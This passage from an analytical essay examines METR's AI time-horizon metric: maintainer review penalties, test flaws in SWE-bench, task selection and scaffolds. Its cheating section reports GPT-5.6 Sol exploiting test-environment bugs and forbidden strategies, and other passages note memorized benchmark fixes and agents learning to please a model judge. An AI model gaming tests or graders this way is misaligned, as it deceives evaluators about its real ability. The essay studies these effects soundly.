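ln(odds of acceptance) = b(log₂ h − log₂ t) − d

Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by b, so the drop of d from review has the same effect as d/b doublings. The horizon therefore shrinks from h to h / 2^(d/b). A 50% horizon still exists for any d, because acceptance approaches 100% on very short tasks.

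Setting d to 0.916 multiplies the odds by 0.4 and gives Opus 4.5 the same 60-minute horizon as a fixed share of 0.7. The two assumptions agree only at that task length.

| Task length | Passes the tests | Accepted, fixed share of 0.7 | Accepted, odds multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 64% | 81% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 56% | 62% |
| 60 minutes | 71% | 50% | 50% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 35% | 29% |
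| 24 hours | 28% | 20% | 14% |

In the last column, maintainers accept 89% of passing changes on five-minute tasks but only 48% on 24-hour tasks. The two assumptions differ even more in their effect on the 80% horizon. With a fixed share of 0.7, there is no 80% horizon, because acceptance never exceeds 70%. The odds penalty shortens the 80% horizon from 27 minutes to less than 6, the same factor as for the 50% horizon. Acceptance rates on very short tasks would help to distinguish the assumptions, but SWE-bench Verified groups all tasks under 15 minutes together.

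Under both assumptions, review shortens every AI model's horizon by the same factor if the slope and the value of c or d stay the same from one model to the next. So even if maintainers accept a smaller share of passing changes on longer tasks, the gap between the two horizons is not necessarily growing. For it to grow, newer models would need a lower c, a higher d or a shallower curve.

METR's average rates allow a rough estimate of d. Going from a pass rate of 58% to an acceptance rate of 23% lowers the log-odds by 1.53, so d is 1.53. At a slope of 0.58, that shortens the horizon by a factor of about 6, close to the median in METR's appendix. With the adjusted acceptance rate of 33%, d is 1.03 and the factor is 3.4.

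### The missing correction for reviewer noise

The choice between those rates matters because the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes. METR corrects for this in its main results by dividing the acceptance rates by the golden baseline of 68%, but it probably did not correct the horizons. Its description of the horizon analysis mentions only a logistic regression on "maintainer merge decisions". Each decision is a yes or a no, so METR could not simply have divided it by 68%.

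The numbers alone are not enough to confirm this. If the 95 issues have the benchmark's usual mix of task lengths, the five maintainer horizons imply an average acceptance rate of about 33% at a slope of 0.4 and 23% at 0.95, so they are compatible with either the adjusted rate or the raw one.

The maintainer horizons are too short if METR did not correct them for the golden baseline. These reviewers would accept 68% of changes as good as the human fixes, so the fair crossing point is half of that, or 34%. Lowering the crossing point from 50% to 34% lengthens a horizon by a factor of 2^(0.66/b), which is about 2.2 at a slope (b) of 0.58. Claude Sonnet 4.5's maintainer horizon would rise from 8 minutes to about 18, and test-only scoring would exaggerate its horizon about threefold instead of sixfold. Across the golden baseline's confidence interval, the exaggeration ranges from about twofold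 to fourfold.

Kwa and colleagues had a similar problem when they calculated a horizon for their own human testers. It came out at around 1.5 hours, even though the testers could spend up to eight hours on a task. The researchers considered this artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to another task. In both cases, people score well below the level one would expect, so judging an AI's result without a human result from the same procedure would be misleading.

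### Most of SWE-bench Verified's tasks have one of two lengths

SWE-bench Verified gives the length of each task as a range, not a measured time. OpenAI, which released the benchmark, counts 196 of its 500 tasks as taking under 15 minutes and 45 as taking more than an hour, which leaves 259 in between. Epoch AI describes most of the tasks as simple bug fixes and says only three take more than four hours. The human fixes for the under-15-minute tasks change five lines on average.

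To fit a curve, METR replaces each time range with its geometric mean. In Kwa and colleagues' version, this gives 3.9, 30, 120 and 480 minutes, and 91% of the tasks are assigned one of two lengths. The curve's slope therefore depends mostly on how success rates differ between those two groups. METR warns that the resulting horizons are less stable than those from its own suite, because finding the 50% point often requires extrapolation.

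Errors in the time estimates may also exaggerate the ratios. Kwa and colleagues' testers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the shortest category, a geometric mean of 33 minutes compared with the estimated 3.9. Two tasks from the one-to-four-hour category averaged 132 minutes, close to the estimated 120. The categories are therefore 31 times apart in the annotators' estimates but only four times apart in the testers' measured times. If the same compression applies evenly between them, a sixfold gap between test-based and maintainer horizons shrinks to about twofold in testers' time. Six tasks are far too few to establish the size of this effect, but they are a good reason not to apply METR's ratio directly to its main chart, which uses testers' times.

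The horizons don't transfer directly between task suites either. GPT-5's test-based horizon is 39 minutes here but was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite, so its two-minute horizon based on maintainers' judgments cannot simply replace its figure on the main chart.

The appendix also compares how fast the two horizons grow. METR estimates that the test-based horizon's doubling time is 9.8 months shorter than the maintainer-based one's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 158 months shorter to 2 months longer. One reason the range is so wide is that the maintainer-based horizons barely follow a trend, at 2, 6, 4, 2 and 8 minutes in order of model release. When growth is close to zero, a small change in it changes the doubling time greatly. METR concludes that the tests greatly overstate the length of the horizon, but draws no firm conclusion about its growth.

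### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, so a time ratio can also exaggerate the difference in what a model can do. They fitted a single flexible curve, called a spline, for all the AI models. Their fuller version uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. It estimates a separate difficulty for each task, based on which models solve it, and the spline describes how the average difficulty rises with human time.

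To check the new curves, the researchers repeatedly left out a fifth of the 79 families of related tasks and predicted the results on them. Both versions had better average scores than METR's shared-slope method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The improvement was too small to distinguish from noise for most individual models, and the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest ones.

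Part of the flatness may come from how the testers spent their time. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This makes a task take people longer without making it much harder for an AI.

On a flat stretch, where difficulty rises little with task time, a small penalty from review shortens the horizon a lot. Four of the five models in METR's appendix have test-based horizons of 31 to 50 minutes, just above the flat stretch, and maintainer horizons of 2 to 8 minutes, inside it. If SWE-bench Verified has a similar flat stretch, much of the fivefold to twentyfold drop could reflect a modest loss of ability. The same penalty would then take a smaller fraction off a 12-hour horizon, because difficulty rises more steeply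 with time there. The reduction for the leading models of 2026 could therefore be smaller than the one METR measured, even if their code has not improved.

The flat stretch may not apply to SWE-bench Verified, because Nguyen and Fithian found it in METR's tasks, which have completion times from testers. Judging by the six tasks the testers attempted, many of the benchmark's fixes would take testers more than 30 minutes, beyond the flat stretch.

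*BRIDGE* (2026), which also estimates task difficulty from AI results, supports the straight line as an overall description. It found that a straight line explains 81% of the variation in difficulty on METR's tasks, and its estimates of human times for SWE-bench Verified, made with this line, agreed with the annotators' categories. But a line can fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, because that range covers only about four of the nearly 17 doublings between the suite's shortest and longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian think this is also why their own ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost exactly.

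Nobody has measured the relation for tasks longer than the 30 hours that METR's suite covers. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that it stays linear beyond that, so even a fixed odds penalty might shorten a one-month horizon by a very different factor than a 12-hour horizon.

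## Which tasks get into the test suites

In both of METR's studies, the reviewers read only work that a program could also grade. The studies therefore measured how lenient the tests were, but not the separate error from leaving out tasks that no test can grade. Replacing every test with a human reviewer would fix the lenient grading but would not add the missing tasks.

Suppose a program can check half of a team's two-hour tasks. An agent passes the tests on 50% of these, but a maintainer would accept its work on only 30%. On the other half, which includes jobs such as choosing between two designs, its work is acceptable only 10% of the time. Careful review of the checkable tasks would lower the agent's score from 50% to 30%, but its success rate across all the two-hour tasks is 20%. If its work were instead acceptable on 60% of the uncheckable tasks, the overall rate would be 45%, and the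 reviewed score would be too low. The size and direction of the error depend on how well agents do the work that benchmarks leave out.

### What a task needs to qualify

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, like those of most AI benchmarks. Each of these conditions excludes some ordinary engineering work.

A self-contained task comes with everything needed to do it. This rules out work that depends on knowledge gained over years on a project, such as the fact that an odd-looking function exists because one customer's system relies on it. It also rules out asking a colleague. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a January note on the metric's limits that no task in the suite involves a back-and-forth with a person (METR, 2026).

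That restriction matters more as tasks get longer, because most projects that take people months require collaboration. In the note's example, an AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project given the same feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the person's whole job unsupervised. Since the suite has no tasks that involve a manager, the horizon doesn't show which is true.

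A well-specified task states what counts as finished. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, criticizes METR's chart but praises the quality of its tasks. In one METR task, the programmer writes functions that process payments and catch duplicates across different time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes. That time does not include working out the rules, which someone at a company would have to do first, perhaps by asking the finance department which near-matches it treats as duplicates.

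Cotra considers the software tasks in METR's suite "not highly precisely specified" compared with some others that agents have tried. Her examples of very precisely specified work include writing a web browser or a C compiler, a program that turns C code into machine instructions. Such jobs would take a person weeks or months, and Cotra writes that agents did them imperfectly but better than expected from their measured horizons. METR's horizons may therefore be too short for the most precisely specified work and too long for work with vaguer goals.

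Automatic scoring works only when a program can check that the result is correct. A script can compare a converted data file with the right answer, or time a trading tool to confirm that it runs 30 times faster. It can't check whether a team was right to keep an old database for another year or whether a feature was worth building. Naam argues that automatic scoring biases benchmarks toward tasks with clear-cut answers, even within computer science.

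Benchmark builders also select for difficulty. According to METR's note, they mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but acknowledges that some selection bias is possible.

Horizons also vary widely among tasks that a program can check. When METR applied its method to other fields, it found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because the models interpret images poorly. Even the link between length and difficulty may depend on which tasks a benchmark includes. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 paid freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, and METR's note says the reason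 is unclear.

### How METR's tasks differ from real ones

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge five systematic differences between their tasks and real work. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Feature | METR's tasks | Example from ordinary engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program scores every task | A lead engineer judges whether a redesign was worth the disruption |
| Other agents | No task involves cooperating or competing with one | Two teams need incompatible changes to the same database |
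| Limited resources | Few tasks require careful use of something scarce | An experiment has to fit into a fixed budget of computing time |
| Cost of mistakes | Very few tasks punish a single mistake | One wrong command deletes customers' data |
| Environment | It usually changes only when the agent acts | Colleagues keep editing the same files while the work is under way |

A benchmark could simulate all of these except the first and still use automatic scoring. A program can check whether an agent finished within its computing budget or deleted a table it should have kept. METR's suite has so few unforgiving tasks partly because timing humans on them can be expensive. If one slip can ruin an eight-hour attempt, METR may have to pay for several attempts before one succeeds and provides a human time.

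Kwa and colleagues write that these differences cast doubt on whether the rapid progress on their suite and other benchmarks will generalize to real work. They tested part of this concern with their own data.

### Whether progress was slower on messy tasks

The team rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether resources were limited, whether the situation was novel and whether the environment changed on its own. Each task's messiness score reflects how many of the factors apply. The team did not score the very short tasks, which take people 30 seconds or less.

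Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. This matched what the researchers had noticed in transcripts of 63 failed attempts by GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1. Agents had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback on their work or had to look for information they hadn't been given.

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay in the online publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. The best models of the time completed about half of the whole suite. That gap overstates the effect of messiness, because the whole suite includes 66 very short tasks, which are much easier for models. Messier tasks may also take longer on average, which would account for some of the low score.

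Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If messiness, like review, lowers every model's odds of success by the same factor, it shortens horizons without slowing their growth. Horizons may even have grown faster on the messy tasks, because equal gains in percentage points can multiply the odds by more when success rates are lower. A rise from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by 3.9, while a rise from 40% to 60% multiplies them by 2.25.

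This comparison is useful evidence that METR's trend is not limited to its tidiest tasks, but it can only test features that vary within the suite. A program scored every task, no task involved other agents, and very few penalized single mistakes. Even the messier half of the tasks may be much tidier than an engineer's normal work.

A maintainer might reject code that passed the tests, and this might happen more often on messy tasks than on tidy ones. Success rates based on tests would not show the difference. With 104 rated tasks, each half has only about 52, so the analysis could also easily miss a moderate difference between the trends. Kwa and colleagues conclude that their checks found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but do not rule out much slower progress on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

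### Witkin's critique and METR's clarifications

Witkin argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. METR accepts that messier tasks are closer to real engineering, so he thinks there is a strong case for treating the results on those tasks as the main finding. He writes that the benchmark would not have had the same impact if METR had publicized a chart on which no model passed 30%. This is a strong argument against using the headline horizon to judge what current agents can do in a real job, but a weaker one about growth, because performance on the messier half of the tasks rose too.

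Witkin also thinks models may have seen some of the answers in training. About 34% of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions. METR used only part of that collection, so he looked up the groups of related tasks it included and could identify 35 of the 46. Of those, eleven consist of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks are public but the solutions are not. Memorized solutions would raise success rates on some tasks but not others, which makes it hard to tell how much of a model's score reflects skill. Marcus, however, says that most of METR's problems are unpublished. The two accounts may be compatible, because Witkin counted groups and the groups differ in size.

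Witkin's most serious objection is to the human times. The HCAST team recruited 140 testers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. Each tester attempted about four tasks, which Witkin estimates left around three successful attempts per task. He considers this sample far too small and too narrow to represent software engineers in general.

Witkin argues that the testers had a reason to work slowly because they earned $50 to $100 an hour, but their bonuses make this less clear. A tester who succeeded got half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all testers spent on the task, and the fastest tester also got the full rate multiplied by that average. On a task that takes two hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would make $80 by taking an extra hour but could lose a $160 speed bonus. The scheme therefore rewards slowness only in testers who don't expect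 to be the fastest. Kwa and colleagues worried instead that it encouraged people to rush.

METR's January note accepts much of this kind of criticism. It warns that a 50% horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation either, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, which may take a person longer to fix. The note also agrees that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers, but its author thinks it mattered most to choose one standard for the human times and apply it consistently.

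The note still defends the growth rate of one doubling every six to seven months, and the resulting forecast of a one-month horizon around 2030. It argues that the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grows with task length would barely change the doubling time. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If testers' times were accurate for the shortest tasks but three times too long for the longest, and the error grew evenly in between, it would account for 1.6 of those doublings. A doubling time of 207 days would become about 235. The measurement of recent growth is less certain. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the author's, pointed out that most of the longer tasks have estimated times, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the measured speed-up in 2025.

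This is a good answer to Witkin's complaint about the testers, at least for the long-run trend, but it does not settle the problem of task selection. Even with accurate human times for the checkable tasks, researchers could not tell whether models improve faster at those tasks than at other work.

### Why training could widen the gap

AI companies now train their models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This works best where checking is quick and reliable, as with code that has tests and mathematics problems with known answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, describe striking gains in such fields. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, the leading score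 rose from about 5% to 25% during 2025. They add that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real applications.

Horizon tasks and training problems both need a program that can recognize success. As METR explains in its note, AI companies can train on any task a program can grade. To build gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance at all, METR would have to create more realistic training problems than the companies do, which is hard. Each new generation of models could therefore improve more on METR's kind of task than on work without an automatic check, even if no company trained on the suite itself.

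Some training might resemble the suite's tasks much more closely. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the published description of HCAST gives the topic of every task, and that many of the tasks in the range that mattered for 2025's models were cybersecurity contests. Training on such contests would lengthen a model's horizon. A company could do this just to improve its model's security skills.

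The messiness comparison is weak evidence against this concern because it covered models released between 2019 and early 2025, when reasoning models, which rely heavily on this kind of training, were still new. Similar progress on messy and tidy tasks up to then doesn't show that progress stayed similar afterward. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks assigned by its own employees than on METR's original suite, though people disagree about what the difference means.

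Training may expand beyond tasks that a program can check. For example, a developer can have experts write criteria for a good design document, then have a second language model grade each attempt against them and use the grade as the reward. Cognition already uses a model to judge readability in its FrontierCode benchmark. If model judges became as reliable as experts, companies could train agents on much of the work that tests cannot grade, and the gap between agents' performance on checkable and uncheckable work might stop growing or even shrink. Benchmark builders could use the same judges to include tasks they now have to leave out.

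But an agent trained this way learns whatever the judge rewards. If the judge scores confident explanations too highly, the agent may learn to write those instead of producing better designs. If the benchmark relied on a similar judge, it would repeat the error of test-only scoring. Neither people nor machines can judge some kinds of work quickly. For example, a new research direction may take years to prove right or wrong.

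### METR's judgment tasks

Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update and the new TH2 suite cover some of this missing work. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

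Some work, such as designing an evaluation, is hard to test automatically. The designer has to judge what is worth measuring, whether a model could get a high score by a shortcut, and whether researchers would learn anything new from the result. A program can confirm that the evaluation runs, but that doesn't show the evaluation is useful.

METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These results can both be true if the bar is lower than the standard a design must meet for METR's staff to use it. On that reading, the designs improved considerably in a year but still had little practical value to the people who judged them.

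Models were worse than humans at judging the philosophical arguments. This is relevant to the proposal to train agents with model judges, because it suggests that models' grades are still less reliable than people's in at least one field without clear right answers. Models might be better judges of code, however, because they can run the program and look up the project's conventions.

METR had used human scoring before, in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and reported that this broadly matched the model's results on manually scored tasks. This is some evidence that the automatic scores were not far off, but a broad match cannot rule out a twofold or threefold exaggeration when the range spans more than a factor of four.

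Human ratings are also difficult to turn into a trend. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar shows improvement but gives no doubling time, and the raters' standards may shift from year to year. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations but said a fuller understanding will take much more work. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

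## Scoring errors that run in other directions

Tests that let bad code through make an agent's measured time horizon too long. Other errors make it too short, and a few can do either. Some of these errors come from the grader, which may fail correct work or count a cheating attempt as a success. Others come from the human completion times METR uses to measure task length, or from the tools METR gives the agents.

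### Tests that reject correct work

A test written for one particular fix may reject a different fix that works just as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI picked these because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. They judged 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible.

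In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require details of the solution that the task description doesn't mention. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The human fix added a function called get_annotation, which the tests import by name, so an agent that solved the problem without a function of that name would fail with an import error. In another 26 tasks, the tests check behavior that the description omits. A task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes one bug, but the human fix resolved three and the tests cover them all. Models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

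OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. The five models in METR's maintainer review passed the tests on about 58% of issues. If they failed every flawed task but would have passed them all under fair tests, their pass rate would have been about 74%. That would make their test-based horizons 2.4 times longer, assuming the shared slope of 0.58 and an increase in the odds of success by the same factor at every task length. The real effect is probably smaller, since the models would not have solved all the flawed tasks and may have passed some of them.

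METR's maintainers found much less of this error. Only one of 27 issues had a change that they accepted after it had failed the tests. If the tests wrongly fail one change in 27, correcting for this adds less than two percentage points to the pass rate and about 8% to the horizon. With so few issues, though, the true share could be as high as about 19%.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular failed change deserved merging. If METR's issues were typical, about ten of the 27 would have flawed tests. The models would have written correct code for only some of those ten, and the maintainers accepted only about 40% of the changes that passed the tests. The expected number of acceptances is therefore at most four, and the single acceptance observed is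 not far below that in such a small sample.

Strict tests can cancel only part of the error from lenient ones. If the models had solved all 82 flawed tasks, and maintainers had accepted 58% of those solutions (the same adjusted share as for passing changes), the acceptance rate would have risen by about 9.5 percentage points, which is less than half of the 24-point gap.

Strict tests can also hide progress. A model that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%. The best score on the benchmark rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. A much better model gains only a few points near such a ceiling, so its measured horizon grows too little.

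Memorization raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. In one django task, the tests require a parameter, edit_only, that the description does not explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included the fact that django had introduced this parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or task descriptions, but did not estimate how many points memorization adds overall. OpenAI benefits when a failure is attributed to the benchmark, but its audit also exposed memorization by its own models.

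OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, then found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by engineers, five to a task, found 249. OpenAI says many of the faults arose because programmers wrote the tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with maintainers, and not to define what any correct solution must do.

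Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests are too lenient. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was tests that let incomplete fixes pass, and the agents judged the same of 4.1%. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound by the two counts, so at least 8 to 14 points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Models could have passed those tasks through lenient tests, good guesses about unstated requirements or memorized fixes.

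METR's main chart does not use either benchmark. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that every task in the original suite had been completed by at least one person working from the instructions provided. This rules out impossible tasks, though a test could still reject an unusual but correct answer.

### Cheating attempts

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In June, METR (2026) reported three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how METR treats these attempts.

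| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at the rate METR measured for models since 2023.

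A few attempts can matter this much because only the longest tasks provide much information about a leading model's horizon. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post from April 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. The model succeeded on 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks that take people under four minutes, and on 94% at tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour. These results barely help to find the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Excluding Sol's cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have helped.

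Counting cheating as failure may make the horizon too short, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success makes the horizon too long, because finding a loophole does not show that the model could do the work. A grader that only checks whether the tests pass would give the highest figure. METR's figure of 11.3 hours depends on detecting the cheating, and any missed cases would make even this figure too long.

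METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, but says it did not change any of its conclusions as a result.

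This error could also distort the trend. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported some cheating that a program could not detect, but wrote that it did not meaningfully affect their results. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent program. If newer models cheat more often, growth will look slower when the attempts are counted as failures and faster when they are counted as successes. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often models cheat, so the rate can change without any change in ability.

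### Outsiders' hours and insiders' hours

In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code. Four issues had times for both. On three of them, the maintainer took five minutes and the contractor took 69 to 93 minutes. On the fourth, the maintainer took 20 minutes and the contractor took 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before it could be merged.

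One of the five-minute issues asked for simple comments in ten Python files. It took a contractor 93 minutes, and AI models failed it in about 30 attempts. Contractors often struggled because they did not know the project's tools. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase.

Dividing a 12-hour horizon by 5 to 18 gives 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of a maintainer's time, but this correction is probably too large. METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, whereas these issues came from its ordinary work. The extra time was also similar on all four issues, between 64 and 93 minutes, as if each contractor had spent about an hour and a quarter learning the project and then worked at a normal pace. If the extra time stayed that small, it would make up only about a tenth of a 12-hour task. But longer tasks may require learning more of the code, and four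 short issues are too little evidence to tell.

METR's testers may also be more skilled than typical engineers, which Kwa and colleagues think could make some tasks look too short. A horizon could therefore be longer than the time a company's own specialist would need, but shorter than the time an average programmer new to the project would need.

Experience with a project also affects grading. When different maintainers scored the same solutions to these issues by hand, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%. For contractors, the correlations were only 50 to 60%. Replacing tests with reviewers who don't know the project would therefore introduce much new error.

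### Failed attempts and uncertain times

Kwa and colleagues left failed human attempts out of the average times partly because many people gave up for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as boredom or a lack of relevant expertise. But on long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so the average may come from unusually fast or lucky people, which makes long tasks look shorter than they are. Kwa and colleagues therefore think they may have underestimated both the models' horizons and the speed of improvement.

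In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, published on 29 November 2026, including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. METR also treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from one or two people or from a researcher's estimate. Accounting for that uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

Doubling times changed by less than 10%. The spread between testers was a factor of 2.3. Even if every horizon were wrong by that much, a forecast date would shift by only about five months at the growth rate since 2023, or eight months at the slower rate since 2019.

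An error that grows with task length remains a risk. If METR's strongest testers took the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Newer models' horizons depend more on these tasks, so correcting the times would lengthen those horizons most and make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this. The reanalysis also keeps METR's link between time and difficulty, although Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with task time between 2 and 30 minutes. Suites with longer tasks may not solve the timing problem, since Newsroom America describes the human times for METR's new, much longer tasks as estimates.

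A mistake in METR's curve fitting did affect newer models more. It involved regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. When METR corrected the mistake in early 2026, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20% and earlier models' fell by less. The uncorrected chart had therefore made growth look slightly too fast.

People also fail more often on long tasks, so measuring models at a fixed 50% success rate may understate their ability relative to people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post, instead measures the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's testers. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

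The new measure is extremely unstable because the human and AI success curves can run nearly parallel, so a small change in either moves their crossing point a long way. A related LessWrong page is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. If well-paid people could do about twice as well as METR's testers on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by this measure would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when AI matches people moved much less, from early to late 2026. The comparison is a good reason to collect better human data, but not to replace METR's measure with this one.

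### Commercial coding tools

METR mostly runs models in its own scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to a computer and return the results. Anthropic and OpenAI have put much more work into their coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, than METR has put into its scaffolds. If these tools make the models more capable, METR's horizons are too short. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* made this criticism until a commenter pointed out that METR had already tested whether the tools help.

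In that test, METR (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on the newer task suite and compared the results with those from two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe has the model propose several actions and rate them before carrying one out. METR resampled the data many times to see how often each tool came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is effectively a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so if anything it did worse. Neither difference was statistically significant.

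METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) in case the lower limit was holding back its performance, but the horizon barely changed. The lack of a user may have hurt the commercial tools' performance. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, although nobody was there to answer. METR thinks OpenAI's specialized GPT-5-Codex model might do better in Codex, but doubts it would more than double the horizon.

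METR's scoring code had also rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR corrected those scores, so the errors did not affect the comparison, but they show that METR's own suite can produce the same kind of error as the SWE-bench tests.

The result may not hold for other tasks or newer models. A commenter on the forum post noted that differences between scaffolds are larger in results from Cognition and the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench. METR's comparison also used automated grading, so it could not show whether Claude Code or Codex produces code that maintainers accept more often.

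The table shows which way each error moves the measured horizon. The error sizes come from different benchmarks and models, so multiplying them together would not give a valid overall correction.

| Source of error | Effect on the measured horizon | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct work (SWE-bench Verified) | Too short | 8% from METR's sample; up to about 2.4 times from OpenAI's audit |
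| Models remember the fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | Too long | Unknown; GPT-5.2 solved 31 near-impossible tasks |
| Cheating counts as success | Too long | At least 24 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with counting it as failure |
| Outsiders' times stand in for insiders' | Too long for an insider | 5 to 18 times on four short issues; probably less on long tasks |
| Failed human attempts drop out | Too short | 28 to 47% |
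| Human times are wrong by a common factor | Either way | 2.3 times, if the error equals the spread between people |
| METR's scaffolds replace commercial tools | No clear effect | Neither difference statistically significant |

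## What merge rates on public repositories can and cannot tell us

METR had to hire maintainers to judge agents' code, but the maintainers of public projects make similar judgments every day. Agents have opened hundreds of thousands of pull requests on GitHub, a website that hosts open-source code, and anyone can look up which ones were merged. However, people choose which agent code to submit and often improve it first, so the merged share doesn't measure how often agents produce acceptable work unaided. Researchers therefore can't simply use it in place of hired reviewers to correct benchmark scores.

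### Merge rates by agent

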